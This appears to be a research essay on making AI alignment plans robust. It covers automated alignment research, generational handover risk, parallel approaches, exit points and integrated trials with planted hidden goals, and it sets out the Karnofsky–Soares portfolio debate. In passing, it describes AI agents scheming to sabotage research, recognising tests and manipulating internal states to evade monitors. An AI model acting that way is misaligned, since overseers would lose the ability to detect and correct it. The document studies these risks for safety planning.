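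The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about errors had expected the agents to get stuck in ones they couldn't resolve. The same group gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. These forecasters had relevant expertise, yet they were too pessimistic about the engineering and, if anything, slightly too hopeful about a paper's acceptance.

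Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents willingly dropped appealing claims that their experiments didn't support. This is better behaviour than Epoch AI saw, but five runs are too few to show how common either kind of behaviour is.

The results on checking are harder to interpret. Copies of the agent reviewed its drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use them to train AI agents to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Open-ended alignment research by AI is at about level 3, since agents can carry out the steps but haven't yet produced a good result.

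### When one generation vouches for the next

In a chemical plant, all the steps run at the same time and an engineer can measure what comes out. Here, each generation of AI helps to decide whether the next is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the sequence:

1. Developers confirm that the first research agents aren't scheming.
2. People and agents together do research on aligning the next generation, then estimate the chance that it is scheming.
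3. If the risk looks low enough, developers put the new agents to work, including on the assessment of the generation after that.

An agent that schemes could sabotage the research, but the paper is mainly about a less obvious danger, which is that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent does what its developers intended. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

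Agents with the same weights and training data may also repeat one mistake across hundreds of studies. Even if each study were correct within its limits, people would be overconfident if they counted the studies as independent evidence.

The paper acknowledges that human research has all these weaknesses to some degree. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. In most sciences, such corrections can come late without serious harm. In alignment, developers might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous system. The paper doesn't estimate how often undetected errors would occur, so it gives a reason to expect this failure without showing that it is likely.

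Some invented numbers show how such errors build up. Suppose that each time a trustworthy generation assesses its successor, there is a 2% chance that it approves a misaligned one. In the middle column, a misaligned generation always produces another one. In the right-hand column, each later handover has a 50% chance of correcting the problem.

| Handovers so far | Chance that the current generation is misaligned, if errors always carry forward | The same chance, if half are corrected at each handover |
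|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.8% |

If errors always carry forward from one generation to the next, the risk keeps growing even when every assessment is 98% reliable. If errors have some chance of being corrected, the risk soon levels off, although a misaligned generation could do serious harm before anyone corrects it. Correction depends on later checks finding mistakes that earlier agents helped to make, which they probably can't do if they rely on those agents' tools, data and conclusions.

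The 2% has to cover both the new agents' goals and people's ability to judge the research those agents will do. Without that ability, people won't be able to assess the next generation of agents. Judging the research gets harder as it becomes more complicated.

### More capability, less time

Progress in AI capabilities supplies the first part of the plan. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. This difficulty affects alignment because developers need to know when an AI is capable enough to do the research and when it is capable enough to be dangerous.

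The progress that makes AI useful for alignment research also brings dangerous systems closer. Suppose AI becomes good enough for alignment research in two years and uncontrollable in four unless alignment is solved. If AI agents need three months for the research and people need 18 months to check and apply it, they finish with three months to spare. If AI progress is twice as fast, the agents are ready after one year, but the time for using them shrinks from 24 months to 12. People would still need 18 months to check and apply the research, so they would finish too late even if the agents did it instantly.

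Alignment research may also speed up less than capability research. A developer can find out within hours whether a change makes a model better at programming. The agents in the August trial got feedback just as quickly, since each method trained for about 30 minutes on one processor. Chen and colleagues warn that some of the harder faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and that reliable results could take many such runs. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, but those predictions would need checking too.

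Carlsmith therefore still wants developers to slow down, even if they succeed in automating alignment research. He supports the plan because he doubts they will agree to wait long enough for people to do all the work, and considers it unwise to count on the problem being easy. A developer who hands research to AI may need a much shorter pause than one who relies on people alone, but would have to be ready to pause when the agents produce results faster than anyone can check them.

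## Ways to make a plan depend less on every part working

A developer who can't count on a pause can still change the plan by trying several versions of the weakest part at once, dropping or postponing parts that aren't ready, testing a small version of the whole plan early, or favouring parts that would be useful even if the plan failed.

### Several attempts at the weakest part

Suppose one approach to a part works with probability p, and researchers try k approaches that succeed or fail independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one works is

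1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier example of a plan with one weak part, three parts each had a 95% chance of being ready and the fourth had a 40% chance, so extra money was best spent on the fourth. The table shows what happens when researchers try more approaches to the fourth part.

| Approaches to the weakest part | At least one works, if independent | Whole plan works, if independent | Whole plan works, with a shared obstacle |
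|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 41% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% | 43% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 43% |

The last column assumes a 50% chance that something blocks every approach to the weak part. For example, neural networks might be too tangled for any tool to read. If nothing blocks them, each approach works 80% of the time. Adding a second approach that faces the same obstacle raises the part's chance of working only from 40% to 48%. Adding one that avoids the obstacle would raise it to 55%, even if that approach worked only 25% of the time. The best backup is therefore often a weaker method that fails for different reasons.

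Backing up individual parts also works better than backing up the whole plan. If a plan has five independent parts, each with an 80% chance of working, two complete copies give a 55% chance that at least one copy works. Two versions of every part give 82%, because a working version of one part can be combined with a working version of another. But that assumes the versions are compatible in all 32 combinations, and alignment techniques often interfere with one another.

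The economist Richard Nelson showed in 1961 that parallel work can even save money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through his example, in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

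| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| 2 at once | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| 3 at once | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| 4 at once | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 | $146.1m |

The second prototype raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. That saves $12 million on average, more than the prototype costs. Nelson had not considered building prototypes one at a time, which is cheapest but slowest, so Scherer added the last row.

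*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel work when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. Alignment research seems to meet all three conditions. But in the fighter example, parallel work also depends on test flights that distinguish good designs from bad ones. Otherwise, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time. Tests of alignment techniques on today's models are only partly informative, since they can expose some bad methods but can't confirm that a good one will work on a much more capable system.

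The right number of approaches to try depends on their odds of success. Researchers at RAND thought the benefit of adding more fell quickly after three or four, but Scherer found that long shots with large payoffs justify many more. In one of his calculations, each experiment has a 1% chance of success, and the most profitable number to run at once is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. Spreading the work over two rounds is more profitable still. It allows up to 174 experiments and raises the chance of at least one success to 83%, but takes 1.4 years on average instead of one.

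### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the best-known case of parallel research. A bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and a design that would bring the material together fast enough to explode. In May 1942 the government was supporting five methods of producing the material, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that dropping some methods early might mean betting on "the slower horse". At Los Alamos, most of the work went into a gun that would fire one piece of material at another. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which explosives crush a core.

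By the summer of 1944, both routes to an atomic bomb were in trouble (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). The first plutonium samples from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a gun-type bomb would never work with plutonium. It would probably work with uranium, but none of the separation methods had produced uranium that was pure enough.

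The backups saved both routes. Robert Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks, and the implosion bomb worked in its first test a year later. For uranium, the managers added a separation method they had rejected at the start. They also stopped treating the methods as rivals and used them in sequence, each enriching the uranium a little further.

This last step worked because every method produced uranium, just at different levels of purity. Alignment techniques can rarely be combined so easily. The change also made the uranium route depend on more parts working, since several plants now had to run in sequence. That was still better than relying on a single method, because none could finish the job alone.

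The Manhattan Project is weak evidence about how often parallel research succeeds, because writers chose it as an example for its success and it had almost unlimited money. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, advised building two plants when one method was good and another merely promising, because "Time was more important than money". Alignment researchers may have a similar deadline but a smaller budget. The project is more useful for showing that a backup needs its own staff and early results. Oppenheimer would have had little to expand in 1944 if a small group had not already been working on implosion.

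### Dropping parts and setting exit points

A plan can also leave out parts that aren't ready. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that fast-track weapon programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Department of Defense agreed. A technology developed separately can go into a later version of the weapon without delaying the first.

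If a plan needs five independent parts, each with an 80% chance of working, removing one raises the plan's chance of success from 33% to 41%, and removing two raises it to 51%. But a plan can drop a required part only by attempting less. Buhl and colleagues did this when they limited their debate-trained agent to research inside a company, so they didn't have to argue that it would be safe everywhere else. Such limits make the system less useful, and it may lose out to a rival's.

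GAO's *Leading Practices* (2022), based on interviews with 13 successful companies, describes how they postpone features that threaten the schedule to a later release. The chip maker Qualcomm told GAO it preferred "good enough on time" to "perfect but late". The aircraft maker Gulfstream also drops features to meet deadlines, but puts safety ahead of the schedule.

AI developers need the same exception. If a developer drops a monitor to meet a release date, it releases the model without the monitor's protection. In a safety plan, it is usually better to drop a capability instead, for instance by releasing the model without internet access until the monitor is ready.

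An exit point is a test result that people agree in advance will end or change the work. For microscope AI, a funder and a research team might agree that by a certain date the transparency tools must detect 19 of 20 models that another team has secretly trained to pursue goals of their own. If the tools fail, the funder stops paying for the full plan and the developer doesn't train the larger model. Without that agreement, a team that catches 15 of the 20 will be tempted to call that good progress and continue.

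Exit points reduce the expected cost of an agenda that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose one part of an agenda costs £2 million and has a 30% chance of working, and another costs £8 million and has a 50% chance. The agenda has a 15% chance of success whichever part is tried first.

| Order of work | Expected cost | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts at once | £10.0m | £67m |
| £8m part first, stop if it fails | £9.0m | £60m |
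| £2m part first, stop if it fails | £4.4m | £29m |

The general rule for independent parts is to start with the one that has the lowest cost divided by its chance of failure, so a cheap part that will probably fail comes first. This takes longer because the second team waits for the first to finish. If the deadline is close, it may be worth paying for both at once, as the Manhattan Project did.

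The companies in GAO's *Leading Practices* (2025) review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic design. ARIA had no such agreed test for its machine-learning grant, but it stopped before spending the money. GAO's evidence for these practices is limited because it chose companies that were already successful and didn't compare them with similar companies that failed, so we can't tell how much of their success came from stopping early.

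### A small trial of the whole plan

According to GAO, leading companies build a prototype with every component in it and have users test it in real conditions before they settle on a design. Pilot plants serve the same purpose in the chemical industry. Few alignment plans have had a similar test, because researchers usually test one technique at a time.

Suppose a developer plans to train a research agent through debate, inspect it with transparency tools, monitor its work and have people approve its results. An integrated trial could go like this:

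1. The developer trains a small model with every technique in place, in the same order as in the real plan.
2. A separate team secretly plants faults, such as a hidden goal in the model, errors in the judges' data or a flaw in the monitor.
3. Researchers use the agent for several weeks of real work whose mistakes can't do serious harm.
4. The agent helps to train and assess a successor, which goes through the same process. This shows whether errors build up from one generation to the next.
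5. The developer repeats the training with one technique missing each time, to find out which techniques help and which interfere.
6. The separate team reveals the faults, and everyone compares the number that got through with a limit they set before the trial.

Repeating the training without each of the four techniques takes four extra runs. Testing every combination would take 16 runs, which is practical only with a small model. The trial also needs many planted faults. If the separate team plants 30 and the safeguards catch them all, the developer can be fairly confident that the safeguards miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. Showing that they miss fewer than one in 100 would require them to catch about 300 without a miss. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of faults that the team thought of.

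Researchers have long disagreed about whether success on a small system means anything for a much more capable one. Nate Soares reproduces part of this dispute in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were teaching image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD" written on it, and hoped to extend the method step by step to advanced AI. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, replied that image classifiers and advanced AI pose separate problems, like building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Gorman answered that researchers have to shrink the problem to something they can study now, and that some of the methods may carry over.

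Today's research agents are much closer to the systems that worry Bensinger than an image classifier was, but the objection still applies to some extent. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working at full scale, and that 90% of plans that would work pass a small trial, as do 60% of those that wouldn't. Passing the trial raises the plan's chance to only 14%, while failing lowers it to about 3%. A small trial is therefore more useful for ruling plans out than for confirming them. But a good plan can also fail a small trial, because some methods may need more capable models. Debate may be one of these, since current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns.

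### Parts that are useful even if the plan fails

Choosing parts that would be useful even if the plan failed reduces the loss from failure, though it doesn't make the plan more likely to work. If microscope AI fails because people can't extract enough knowledge from the model, its transparency tools could still help another developer catch a deceptive model. Soares expects interpretability to fall short of solving alignment but still wants more of it because better tools would strengthen other plans.

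Parts with many uses have two drawbacks. First, they can also help people build more dangerous systems. Soares suspects that interpretability will boost capabilities long before it is good enough for the hardest alignment problems. Second, they have many potential funders, so a charity's money may make little difference. AI companies paid for the provers needed for guaranteed safe AI, so a charity that had funded them might have changed very little. A part that only one plan needs is riskier, but it may not get built without the charity's money.

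### Do partial measures add up?

Some researchers see alignment research as a portfolio in which each project improves the odds a little and many can fail, so success does not depend on one plan. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky argues that the world has more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field never grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He expects every safeguard to have faults, but compares them to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria.

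He starts with AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, which he thinks might be easy to align or might be extremely hard. Simple measures could help, such as rewarding AI "watchdogs" for finding real faults in other AIs, provoking bad behaviour so that training can remove it, and training models on their own internal states. If most human-level systems were aligned, they could do safety research, improve computer security and help people restrain the dangerous ones.

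Karnofsky takes three objections to his scenario seriously: AI might go far beyond human level before anyone has aligned human-level AI, even human-level AI might have ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He considers each less than 50% likely. But if any one of them would be enough to ruin his scenario, the scenario is also conjunctive, because it needs all three to be wrong. If the objections are independent and each is 40% likely, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6^3, or about 22%. That fits his claim of more than 10%, but it is much lower than the 60% chance that each objection is wrong on its own.

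Soares thinks most current measures would fail together. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people clever enough to invent birth control.

One plan he criticises trains a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch deception early and train it away. After a sharp left turn, the first system might think in concepts that the second can't interpret. It might also have gained new abilities outside training, much as people gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes, so further training might not correct it quickly. The detector and the correction would then fail together, along with anything else that relied on them.

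Soares does not object to portfolios as such. He says he would start to like the odds if "about a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas" attacked this problem. If 100 independent agendas each had a 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed. But he thinks most of the field is working on something else, and if only ten of the 100 addressed the problem, the chance would be 18%.

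To support his view, Karnofsky would have to show that safeguards fail in different situations, that people can recover from the failures that get through, and that the period of human-level AI will last long enough to be useful. He accepts that this period could last only months. He also notes that as AI advances, debates become harder to judge, deliberate provocation becomes easier for models to recognise, and models may learn to manipulate their internal states. His measures could therefore still weaken together, as Soares fears, but at a later stage.

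Soares would have to show that the change will be sudden and that it will defeat methods as different as interpretability and debate. This is difficult because his theory predicts little warning. But developers can check a weaker version by testing the same safeguards on every new model and recording which ones get worse at the same time. Reading a model's written reasoning and testing its behaviour have both become less informative with recent models, though the decline was gradual and researchers noticed it. This is worrying but not conclusive, since it is some evidence of shared weaknesses but little evidence of a sudden collapse.

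### When a long shot is worth funding

A plan that will probably fail can still be a good use of money. What matters is how much a grant changes the outcome, compared with what the same money could do elsewhere. Consider a funder with £20 million and two agendas, with invented numbers:

| | Agenda A: a plan with several new parts | Agenda B: better monitors for current models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the grant | 4% | 60% |
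| Chance of success without it | 1% | 45% |
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if it succeeds | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected cut in risk from the grant | 0.30 points | 0.15 points |

Agenda B is 15 times as likely to succeed as agenda A, but a grant to A does twice as much good as a grant to B. The grant raises A's chance of success by three percentage points, and A's success would be worth ten times as much as B's. B would have most of its chance of success even without the grant.

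Small changes can reverse this result. If A cost £60 million for the same benefit, each £20 million would buy a cut of only 0.10 points, and B would be better. B would also be better if A's research helped others build dangerous systems and so added 0.20 points to the risk. The case for A would be stronger if its tools were useful even when the plan failed. If a third project could cut the risk by 0.40 points for £20 million, the funder should reject both A and B.

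The figures for A are also the hardest to estimate. If a critic is right that A's chance of success is 0.4% with the grant and 0.1% without it, the expected cut falls to 0.03 points. An author who is too optimistic and a critic who multiplies too many cautious guesses could easily differ by this much. A funder could respond by giving A £2 million to test its least certain part, with the option to stop before funding the rest.

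Scherer's evidence gives some support to backing several long shots. In studies of commercial innovations, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of total profits, so a portfolio of safe choices could miss most of the value. But unlike investors, who find out which innovations made money, a funder of alignment research may never find out which project prevented a catastrophe, or whether any did.

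A developer deciding whether to build a dangerous system faces a different risk from a funder. The funder of Agenda A loses £20 million if it fails, but a developer who builds a system that only A could make safe has a 96% chance of running it without a working safety plan.
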